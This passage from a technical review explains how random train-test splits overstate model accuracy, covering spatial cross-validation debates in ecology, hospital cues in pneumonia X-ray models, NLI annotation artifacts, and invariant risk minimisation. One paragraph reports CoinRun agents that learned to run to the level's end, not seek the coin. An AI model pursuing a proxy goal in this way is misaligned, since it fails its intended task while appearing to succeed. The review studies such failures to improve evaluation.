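A buffer reduces the data available for training. A ten-cell buffer around a single cell removes about an eighth of the 50 by 50 grid, and one around a central 20 by 20 block removes about half of the 2,100 cells outside the block. Even so, *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* found that methods combining groups of neighbouring test cells with buffers gave the best estimates. If the range is more than half the width of the study area, no arrangement of blocks can make the parts independent.

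Researchers disagree about which autocorrelation range to use, since the predictors, the outcome and the residuals each have their own. Roberts and colleagues treat the range of the residuals as a minimum and recommend also looking at the raw data, because a model that has fitted the spatial structure leaves too little of it in its residuals. In their study of Douglas fir in western North America, the residuals showed almost no autocorrelation beyond about 220 km, but accuracy kept falling past that distance as they moved the test sites further away, with buffers of up to 1,500 km. Unfamiliar climates had only a moderate effect on accuracy, so Roberts and colleagues think it more likely that the model had fitted regional conditions, such as competition and disease, that change over long distances.

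*How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) proves that an image of *n* by *n* pixels with range *r* contains on the order of n²/r² independent samples, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with a range of 50 pixels contains about 400 independent samples, although it has a million pixels. The gap between training and test blocks should grow in proportion to *r* log *n*, somewhat faster than the range itself. If the range differs between parts of the image, such as forest and farmland, using one average range overstates how informative the data are.

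For species maps, *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) found that blocks as wide as the measured range removed most of the bias. Random splits had overstated AUC by up to 0.16. AUC is the probability that the model scores a site where the species occurs above one where it does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a block size that suits one map may not suit another. *Spatial autocorrelation of species diversity and distributions* (Kipson, 2026) reports that a study led by Carmen Soria found that spatial structure varies between species and depends strongly on scale.

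### Forest biomass in central Africa

The best-known demonstration of the problem concerns forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, which researchers use to estimate how much carbon forests hold. Two widely used maps of tropical biomass show opposite patterns in central Africa, even though the models behind them had good validation scores. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the validation method was at fault. They could not test the maps directly because the underlying data were not public, so they applied the same general approach to their own data.

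Their data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees in 113 logging concessions across five countries. They combined the survey plots into 59,857 pixels, each a kilometre wide, and kept 28,225 after removing those with too few plots, too little forest or recent disturbance. A random forest then predicted biomass from 36 variables. Nine came from MODIS, a satellite instrument that measures reflected light, and the other 27 described climate, terrain and soil.

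Under random 10-fold cross-validation, the model explained more than half of the variation in biomass, with an R² of 0.53. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass. The typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the average biomass.

Biomass in these forests is autocorrelated over about 120 km, and many of the predictors over 250 to 500 km. Ploton and colleagues therefore grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14, and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. A model with no predictors that always predicts the training average had an error of 82 tonnes. Compared with that model, the 36 variables reduced the error by 31% under the random split but by only about 5% under the spatial one.

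The researchers then varied the distance directly by picking 1,000 test pixels at random and training the model 16 times for each one, with buffers from 0 to 150 km. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, close to the result of the random split, and about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer. Beyond 100 km, the model had almost no predictive power. The 44 clusters gave a result similar to that of the 50 km buffer, which suggests that they were too small to put every test pixel out of range of the training data, as one would expect for pixels near the edges of blocks.

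A wide buffer might remove every training pixel with a climate similar to the test pixel's, so that the model fails only because the test pixel is unlike the remaining training data. To guard against this, Ploton and colleagues replaced any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the training data left under the widest buffer. This check covers the range of each variable, but perhaps not unusual combinations of values.

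Two further experiments suggest that the model was probably working out where each pixel was and relying on the biomass of training pixels nearby. In the first, Ploton and colleagues trained another random forest on only each pixel's longitude and latitude. It did about as well as the full model at every buffer distance, so the satellite and climate variables had added little beyond location. In the second, they predicted each pixel's coordinates from the 36 variables, with a typical error of about 25 km. Biomass is similar over much longer distances, so a position that accurate is enough to identify training pixels with similar biomass.

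The full model could infer location, did no better than the coordinates-only model, and lost its accuracy at the same distances. Together, these results are strong evidence that it used climate and reflected light mainly to identify location, and predicted the biomass of nearby surveyed forest. Equal scores alone would not prove that the two models worked in the same way.

That is a shortcut in the sense defined earlier. The intended task was to infer biomass from a forest's conditions and appearance, so that the model could map forests nobody had surveyed. The address method scores well wherever surveyed pixels are nearby, and a random split puts some near nearly every test pixel. The three premises of the argument about shared shortcuts all hold. The test pixels came from the same concessions as the training pixels, the same inventories supplied the correct answers, and the method worked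 on pixels the model had never seen. Random cross-validation correctly estimated how well the model would do on more pixels from the surveyed areas, but readers took the score as evidence about the whole map.

A standard check of the residuals would not have revealed the problem. It looks for areas where predictions are consistently too high or too low. The more a model absorbs the geography of its training data, the fewer such areas remain, and this model had already matched the average biomass of each neighbourhood. The remaining errors were local variation with no visible pattern, and even the residuals from random cross-validation showed no spatial structure.

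Ploton and colleagues allow that other ways of using the MODIS data might work better. They claim that the earlier biomass maps would be no better than simple interpolation between the measured points, not that the maps are necessarily wrong. They also found the overfitting less obvious in linear models, which have less freedom to fit local detail.

The same baseline raised doubts about a global map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. The map used 73 predictors and had a reported R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.8 with coordinates alone. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a separate analysis of global nematode maps in which R² was 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation.

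A coordinates-only baseline can also provide evidence that a model has learned more than location. Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, mapped old-growth forest in Romania's Carpathian mountains. They held out large blocks and added buffers of increasing width. Their score combined how many old-growth parcels the model found with how many of its finds were correct, and a model without skill would get 0.21. The coordinates-only model fell to that level with a buffer of about 9 km. With a 10 km buffer, the best satellite-based model still scored 0.73, down from 0.84 without one, so the satellite data evidently carried real information about old-growth forest. Removing the same number of training parcels at random lowered the score much less, which suggests that the drop came mainly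 from losing nearby parcels.

The buffer did reduce the lead that features from TESSERA, an AI model trained on satellite data, had over conventional satellite features. The lead was 0.08 without the buffer and 0.04 with it (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11). A developer who used blocks alone would have had much more confidence in the TESSERA features than the buffered test supports.

### When a random split is enough

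Roberts and colleagues accept that a random split may give a fair estimate of error when the model will predict only within the places and periods it was trained on, or for the same individuals or groups, and when nobody will use it to draw conclusions about causes. Blocking is necessary for predicting to new places, periods, individuals or species, and for identifying causal predictors. In doubtful cases they prefer to block, because they would rather accept slightly pessimistic scores than risk false confidence. However, Linnenbrink and colleagues cite simulations in which spatial splits severely overstated the error.

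Ratsakatika and colleagues used the 10 km buffer to compare sets of features, because they wanted to know which would work in unfamiliar forests. For the final map of their own study area, they chose the model that did best without a buffer, since the unlabelled parcels there lie among labelled ones and the model can legitimately learn from neighbouring ones.

The biomass model could be used in the same limited way. Its expected R² is about 0.5 for a pixel next to a surveyed concession and close to zero for one more than 100 km from any survey. Ploton and colleagues mapped the expected R² for each pixel based on its distance from the nearest survey.

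## When blocked splits are too pessimistic

A blocked split can exaggerate a model's error. If survey sites cover a map evenly, almost every point on the map has a site nearby, so a test that removes the nearby sites is harder than the task the model will face in use. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, raised this objection to the work of Roberts, Ploton and others. They concluded that there is no theoretical basis for using blocks and buffers to measure a map's accuracy.

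### Accuracy as a property of an area

For Wadoux and colleagues, accuracy belongs to a map of a particular area. Suppose the map has *N* cells, with true values zᵢ and predicted values ẑᵢ. Its root mean squared error is

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ(ẑᵢ − zᵢ)² ),

where the sum runs over every cell. Nobody can visit every cell, but once the map exists each cell has a fixed error, and researchers can estimate the average from a sample, much as a poll estimates a vote. They need a *probability sample*, in which every cell has some chance of selection and the researchers know that chance for the cells they select. In the simplest version, they visit *n* cells chosen at random and apply the same formula to those.

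Autocorrelation does not bias this estimate. Neighbours often vote alike, but a poll of randomly chosen residents still gives a fair estimate of the vote. Similarly, a test cell may lie right beside a training site, but so do many cells on the map, and random selection includes them in the right proportion. The estimate requires only that test cells be chosen independently of one another, so test values can still be correlated with training values, which blocks and buffers try to prevent.

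Random cross-validation estimates the measured score *M* for the kinds of places surveyors happened to visit, while a probability sample estimates it for the whole map. If the field measurements are correct and the developer wants only an accurate map of that area, *M* equals the true value *V*, so there is no objective gap.

Wadoux and colleagues also argue that blocking has two conflicting aims: to put test sites far from training sites, and to avoid testing the model on conditions unlike those in the training data. Conditions vary with distance, so removing a region from the training data often removes its climate and soils too.

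### The Amazon experiment

To measure the bias, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin as the truth. In each run they selected 500 one-kilometre cells as a survey, trained a random forest on 28 environmental variables, and compared its predictions with the map in every cell. This gave the true RMSE, which they could use to check each validation method. They did 500 runs for each of three survey designs: a regular grid with a random starting point, cells chosen at random, and cells chosen at random within clusters.

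| Method | Grid or random survey | Clustered survey |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of 500 cells | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random cross-validation | Nearly unbiased | Error too low |
| Blocked cross-validation | Error too high | Error too high |
| Leave-one-out with a 350 km buffer | Error far too high | Error far too high |

The distances help explain the last row. With 500 random sites in a rectangle of this size, the average cell is about 28 km from the nearest site. The buffered test put every test site at least 350 km from the training data, and almost no cell on a randomly surveyed map is that far from a site. A buffer around a central site also removed about a quarter of the rectangle from the training data. Wadoux and colleagues chose the radius by following Ploton's procedure, which sets it slightly above the autocorrelation range.

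The experiment is strong evidence against reading a buffered score as the error of an evenly surveyed map. It also supports part of Ploton's case, because random cross-validation was too optimistic when the survey sites were clustered, and Ploton's data came from logging concessions with large gaps between them. Wadoux and colleagues accept this and recommend collecting a probability sample. That is often impractical, because some areas are hard to reach and many ecological databases combine records collected for other purposes. Researchers then have to estimate accuracy from clustered data alone, which is harder.

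### Weighting clustered samples

All four members of Wadoux's team took part in a follow-up on this problem. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, argue that the fault lies in the unequal density of the sites. A model usually does best where it has the most training data, and most of the test sites are in the same places. Their remedy is to run random cross-validation and give each squared error eᵢ² a weight wᵢ, the inverse of the density of sites around it:

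RMSE = √( Σwᵢeᵢ² / Σwᵢ ).

In one of their designs, half of the sites fell in a fifth of the area, so sites were four times as dense there as elsewhere. Suppose the squared error averages 1 in the dense part and 4 elsewhere. The unweighted average across sites is 2.5. Weighting by area gives 3.4, the correct average for the whole area.

De Bruin and colleagues tested the method on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, drawing 100 samples of about 5,000 sites under each of five sampling designs. When the sites were spread evenly or at random, blocked cross-validation overstated the error in every sample, while the other methods were nearly always within 10% of the true error. Weighting was less biased than either random or blocked cross-validation in the clustered designs that left no large gaps, but it was still clearly too optimistic when 90% of the sites were in a tenth of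 the area.

The fifth design copied the layout of Ploton's sites in central Africa, which had started the argument, and left much of the map without any sites. Most methods were far too optimistic, and blocking came closest to the true error. Weighting can make a few remote sites count for more, but it cannot provide information about areas without sites. De Bruin and colleagues, who had criticised blocking, do not take this result as a general defence of it. Blocking works only if the held-out blocks happen to be about as hard to predict as the gaps, and nobody can tell in advance how large such blocks should be.

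### Matching distances

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the Amazon simulation in their 2026 paper. They argue that a test should be about as hard as the actual prediction task, and they measure difficulty by the distance to the nearest training site. Most mapping tasks fall between predicting within a randomly surveyed area, which suits random folds, and predicting for a wholly new region, which suits blocks.

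*Nearest-neighbour distance matching* looks for folds that reproduce the distances found on the map. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, describe a version for *k* folds:

1. For each map cell, find the distance to the nearest survey site. The results form a curve G(r), the share of cells with a site within distance *r*.
2. For each survey site, find the distance to the nearest other site. If these distances are not significantly shorter than those in step 1, use random folds and stop.
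3. Otherwise, group the sites by location into *q* clusters. Repeat this for a range of values of *q*, from *k* up to the number of sites.
4. For each value of *q*, merge the clusters into *k* folds so that neighbouring clusters tend to fall in different folds.
5. For each arrangement, find the distance from every site to the nearest site in another fold. This gives a second curve, G\*(r), for the distances during the test.
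6. Compute W = ∫ |G\*(r) − G(r)| dr, the area between the two curves, and keep the arrangement with the smallest *W*.

For example, suppose half the cells on a map are 10 km from the nearest site and half are 50 km away. Random folds that put every test site 10 km from the training data are too easy, with W = 0.5 × 40 = 20 km. Blocks that put every test site 50 km away are too hard by the same amount, so W is also 20 km. If half of the test sites are at each distance, W = 0.

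The 2024 paper tested the method on an artificial variable for Spain and Portugal and got reasonably reliable estimates for all five survey designs, using 100 surveys of 100 sites for each. Across many arrangements of folds, *W* explained 66% of the variation in how far the estimated RMSE was from the true RMSE. With De Bruin's European biomass data, it explained only 28%, and the method was too optimistic for a strongly clustered survey. Distance alone is probably a poorer guide to difficulty across a whole continent, where conditions vary more.

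The method is practical for large datasets. With 4,000 clustered sites, assigning the folds and training the models took 1.2 minutes, compared with 4.8 days for an earlier version that held out one site at a time. However, the developer must know the prediction area in advance.

In the extended Amazon simulation, distance matching was reliable for random surveys, surveys that missed some areas, and clustered surveys. When the model had to predict in a region with no survey sites, every form of cross-validation, including blocking, was too optimistic. Blocking can fail this way because a new region may differ from the training data more than any held-out block does. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting accuracy claims to the *area of applicability*, the part of the map where the predictors differ from the training data no more than they did during cross-validation.

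### Matching conditions as well

A survey can also favour certain conditions. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, propose *target-weighted cross-validation*, which treats each prediction as a task with several descriptors, such as population density and the distance to the nearest training site. The researcher first holds out sites with buffers of varying width, so that the test includes both near and distant predictions. The next step is to sort the tasks into classes by each descriptor and find weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy

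Σ wᵢ g(Tᵢ) = m.

g(Tᵢ) records the classes that task *i* belongs to, and *m* lists the share of the map in each class. For instance, if 98% of the map is rural, rural tasks get 98% of the weight. The estimated error is Σ wᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss on task *i*.

Brenning and Suesse simulated surveys of 200 sites that were chosen at random, in clusters, or mostly from one end of an environmental gradient. Only target weighting and a closely related method that estimates the weights with a classifier were nearly unbiased for all three types of survey. Distance matching corrected the bias for clustered surveys but not for those concentrated at one end of the gradient, where the amount of unpredictable variation also differed.

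They also applied the method to nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, at 503 monitoring stations in Germany. Half of the stations were in the most densely populated 2% of the country, and the variation that a simple model left unexplained was about three times as large in cities as in the countryside. Weighted estimates of the error were typically 15–35% lower than the others. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the squared error is 3 in the densest 2% and 1 elsewhere, it averages 2 across the stations but 1.04 across the country, so the RMSE for the country is 28% lower.

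Random cross-validation was apparently too pessimistic here, although clustered data usually make it too optimistic. Brenning and Suesse had no probability sample to confirm this. Their estimate relied heavily on a few rural stations and was only about as precise as one from 63 equally weighted observations.

### Estimating accuracy and detecting reliance

The dispute combines the question of how accurate a model will be in a given area with the question of whether it relies on a cue that fails elsewhere. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML*, similarly distinguishes a map's accuracy from a model's performance under other conditions. Rolf argues that spatial cross-validation can be essential for preventing overoptimism about new regions and still be the wrong way to estimate a map's accuracy. Wadoux and colleagues object that nobody has explained what it means to validate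 a model rather than a map. For a gate, validating a model could usefully mean measuring how much accuracy it loses when a cue stops working.

A model that relies on location, as Ploton's appeared to, could still map an evenly surveyed area well. *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling* (2024) found that adding predictors such as coordinates improved models when their errors were autocorrelated and the sites were spread regularly or at random. Testing on a probability sample would correctly give such a model a good score for that area, but would not show that it fails where there are no surveyed sites nearby. To find that out, the developer has to make the model extrapolate, which is what Wadoux and colleagues criticise in blocking. Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that models meant to explain a pattern probably need such tests.

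A drop in accuracy under blocking does not by itself prove that a model relies on location. De Bruin and colleagues point out that models trained without a whole block tend to be worse than the final model, which is trained on all the data. Ploton's comparison with a coordinates-only model is stronger evidence of such reliance.

Reweighting can correct for a shortcut, but only if the developer already suspects it. In the earlier example, a cue matches the label in 1,900 of 2,000 held-out cases but only half the time in use. If the 100 cases where the cue is wrong receive half of the total weight, the cue rule scores 50% and the intended rule 80%, so the gate selects the intended rule. The scores become less precise, however, because the 2,000 cases now carry about as much information as 380 equally weighted ones. The developer must also know how often the cue will be wrong in use. If the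 cue matched the label in every held-out case, no weighting could reveal the problem. Matching distances would not help either if the cue worked equally well at every distance.

### Ranking candidates

A gate that compares two candidates needs to rank them correctly, but it does not need to know their exact errors. Let E₁ and E₂ be the true errors of two candidates, where the first is better, and let b₁ and b₂ be the amounts by which the split overstates them. The gate still chooses the better candidate as long as

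b₁ − b₂ < E₂ − E₁.

If a blocked split overstates both candidates' errors equally, the overstatement cancels out when they are compared. But a gate with a fixed threshold may reject a good model because its error is overstated.

Mohamed and Gong (2026), in *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction*, provide a small test of whether model rankings stay the same when the split changes. They predicted fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) at sensor sites across California, using data from 1,013 low-cost sensors. Their main evaluation used random splits because they wanted to fill in values between sensors in a dense network. They then repeated it with spatial blocks for five models. One was a statistical method that interpolates between neighbouring sites. The other four were hybrids that received that method's prediction, each site's coordinates,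 and readings from nearby sensors.

| Model | RMSE, random split | RMSE, blocked split |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector hybrid | 0.082 | 0.12 |
| Regression hybrid | 0.083 | 0.18 |
| Random forest hybrid | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| Neural network hybrid | 0.099 | 0.22 |
| Interpolation alone | 0.408 | 0.53 |

Mohamed and Gong describe the order of the models as consistent, and it mostly is. The best model and the two worst kept their places even though every error rose, but the regression and the random forest swapped places by RMSE. If the random forest were already in use, a gate with a random split would accept the regression because it reduces the error by 16%, while a gate with a blocked split would reject it because it raises the error by 29%.

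Large differences between models remained when the split changed, but many gates depend on small ones. The comparison is also a mild test, because all five models relied on nearby sensors and blocking removed the same kind of information from each. Candidates that rely on different cues are more likely to switch ranks. In this case, the regression is the better choice for filling in values between existing sensors, and the random forest is safer for parts of California that have no sensors.

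## Shortcuts that survive in machine-learning test sets

Holding out whole regions of a map exposes a shortcut that depends on nearby survey sites. In many machine-learning datasets, the shortcut comes from the way people collected the data, so it holds throughout the dataset, including the test set. Researchers have documented such shortcuts in X-rays, text, sound recordings and video games.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

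In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe the best-known model to use the hospital as a cue. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

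Researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, keeping all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the train-test split so that the network could not score well by recognising patients. Its AUC, the chance of ranking an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals combined. But it was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone, 0.733 on the NIH ones and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

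The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital because the network could distinguish the hospitals. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites, partly by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Identifying the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, because it is the same for all of them.

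Suppose a gate had compared this network with one trained on Mount Sinai data alone. On the pooled holdout, AUC rises by 0.069, from 0.862 to 0.931. The gain is 0.003 within Mount Sinai and 0.016 within NIH, so most of the measured improvement came from separating the hospitals. Accepting the new network might still have been right, since it also scored higher in Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are very uncertain.

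To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a stronger cue for pneumonia, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

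The researchers could not determine which other differences between the hospitals mattered. One such difference was that the program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

Testing a model on X-rays from a hospital left out of training reveals whether it relies on hospital-specific cues, but this test would not catch other shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is visible on the X-ray. A model that looks for tubes could do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

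### Judging a sentence without its premise

In *natural language inference*, a model reads a sentence called the premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' habits left clues to the answers in the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, workers often added a word such as "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that might or might not be true, they often added a purpose, such as dogs running "to catch a stick".

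A simple classifier that read only the hypotheses was right on 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set from other genres, compared with 35% for the most common answer. The change of genre hardly weakened the shortcut, presumably because workers wrote the hypotheses in the same way for every genre.

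Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples by whether the hypothesis-only classifier got them right. The best full model they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, but 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The shortcut may not explain the whole gap, since examples that one classifier gets wrong can be harder in general.

Other shortcuts in the same data do use the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models treat a hypothesis as following from the premise whenever all its words appear there. For the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", this rule gives the right answer if the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge" but the wrong one if it is "The judge paid the actor". Of the 392,702 examples in MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so a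 random holdout of 10,000 would contain about seven that could expose a model using the rule.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, to test whether models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. HANS covers this rule and two narrower versions of it, and in half of the pairs the rule gives the wrong answer. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, which scored 84.1% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On the pairs where the rules gave the wrong answer, the models' accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would score 50%. BERT was never right when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so they were evidently not using the same rules.

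The researchers then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples similar to those in HANS but not taken from it. Three of the four models did very well on HANS afterwards, but the fourth, which could not represent word order, did not. On the ordinary test, BERT's score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, which could easily be chance. The score of SPINN, which uses each sentence's grammatical structure, fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. A developer who accepted or rejected changes based on the ordinary test would barely have noticed the improvement to BERT and would have rejected the one to SPINN.

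The extra training data only partly fixed the problem. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of it, BERT handled some of those types well but got every example of others wrong.

A test can also remove a shortcut but be so hard that nearly every model fails, and then it can't rank them. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset on which models that read only the hypothesis do badly. On its two harder parts, however, a strong model that read both the premise and the hypothesis did not do much better.

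### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the examples so far, the held-out score was too high, but it can also fail to distinguish models that will behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. The training of the network that had to tell stars from moons was underspecified, because rules based on shape and on location both fitted its images. D'Amour and colleagues found that models from one procedure, differing only in details such as their random starting values, could score alike on held-out data but respond differently to changed conditions. A gate that relies on held-out scores cannot distinguish such models, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

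In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) found a similar pattern in methods that learn to recognise a sound from one or five labelled examples. They mixed target sounds, such as coughing, with quieter background sounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, and kept 16,378 mixtures after checking them by ear. In the standard test, each target sound had the same backgrounds in the labelled examples and in the recordings to be classified. In the second test, the backgrounds changed and could also occur with other target sounds. Many methods were much less accurate on the second test, and methods with similar accuracy on the standard test differed markedly. Large pretrained audio models had the same weakness, so small network size alone does not explain it.

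The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin for a reward. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could test the agents on any number of new ones, and the agents did well. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but tended to run past the coin to the end.

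When the coin is at the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end behave alike and earn the same reward. Their behavior can differ only in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

### Nine settings with an inverted shortcut

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to work out what a gate would have done in nine cases. It compared ordinary training with *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a 2019 method meant to make a model ignore unstable cues. Ordinary training pools all the data and minimises the average loss. IRM keeps the data in separate groups (environments) and penalises a model if fitting different environments would mean adjusting its answers in different ways.

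Let Φ(x) be the model's output for a text *x*, where a larger number means more confidence in one of two labels. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment *e*, and let *w* be a number that multiplies the output. In its practical form, IRM minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in environment *e*. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

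Suppose a cue matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of equal size. A model that uses only the cue does best on the pooled data if it is always 80% confident. That is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, so the derivatives are about +0.14 and −0.14, and IRM penalizes the model. A second model uses the meaning of the text and is right 80% of the time in both environments. With 80% confidence, its derivative is zero in each. The two models have the same average loss, so ordinary training favors neither, but IRM favors the second.

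Grunenwald and colleagues used three collections: Amazon book reviews to sort into helpful and unhelpful, news articles to sort by topic, and film plots to sort into thrillers and romances. In each, they created a shortcut in three ways:

- They inserted a word that usually matched the label.
- They made a hidden variable influence both the label and an inserted cue.
- They selected examples in which a feature of the text usually agreed with the label.

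The shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other. In the final test it was reversed, so it pointed to the wrong answer. Both methods trained only a final layer on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose own parameters stayed fixed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data and source of the shortcut | Validation: ordinary | Validation: IRM | Inverted: ordinary | Inverted: IRM |
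|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, inserted word | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| News, inserted word | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Films, inserted word | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Reviews, hidden variable | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| News, hidden variable | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Films, hidden variable | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Reviews, selection | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| News, selection | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
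| Films, selection | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

Selecting models by validation score would have favoured ordinary training over IRM in all nine settings, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The validation sets had roughly 9,000 to 13,000 examples, so even the smallest lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the inverted test, IRM scored higher in every setting, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On average, selecting by validation score would have raised validation accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on the inverted test by 33. Tuning IRM on the same validation set would not have solved the problem, because it would have favoured a weak penalty, and IRM with λ = 0 is ordinary training.

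Few real uses would invert a cue completely, so whether to use IRM depends on how often the cue misleads. If some uses resemble the validation data and the rest resemble the inverted test, IRM is the better choice once the inverted share passes a break-even point. For film plots with an inserted word, that point is about 4%, because IRM loses 2.2 points on the validation data and gains 58.1 on the inverted test. The break-even point is 36% for news articles with a selected feature and between 9% and 24% in the other seven settings.

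The researchers also tested cues they had not invented, such as gender, which predicts profession in short biographies. For ten pairs of professions, each with one typically male and one typically female, they sampled the training data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When they reversed this relation in the test data, models trained the ordinary way were right 43% of the time on average, and models trained with IRM 79%.

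IRM did less well when the cue was an actor's name in a film review. In training, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. After ordinary training, the model was right on 87.0% of reviews where the name agreed with the verdict and 57.4% where it disagreed. With a strong IRM penalty, the figures were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. On a test that mixed all three kinds of review, ordinary training scored 73.9% and IRM 70.4%. Because this score averaged over the three kinds, a gate using it would still have picked the model that relied more on the names.

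Grunenwald and colleagues point out that most of their cues were artificial and that they did not retrain the whole language model, as developers usually would. They also cite a large earlier benchmark in which IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about validation scores than about whether IRM works as a remedy.

### Balanced and inverted medical images

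Removing a correlation from a test set is a milder change than inverting it, and is sometimes too mild to reveal a problem. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on data in which a cue matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. In chest X-rays, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the diagnosis was drusen (small deposits under the retina) and the cue was an artificial distortion of the image.

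They tested each network on three versions of the test data. The *original* version was the collection's own test set. In the *balanced* version, the cue had no relation to the diagnosis. In the *inverted* version, 95% of the images had the combinations of cue and diagnosis that were rare in training.

The table compares ordinary training with one of the best remedies, which repeats rare combinations of cue and diagnosis until the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis. The remedy also penalises the network if the features it uses for the diagnosis carry information about the cue. The scores are AUC in percent, so random guessing scores 50.

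| Images and training | Original | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ordinary | 79 | 79 | 46 |
| Chest X-rays, remedy | 88 | 88 | 85 |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 99 | 92 | 74 |
| Retinal scans, remedy | 99 | 99 | 98 |

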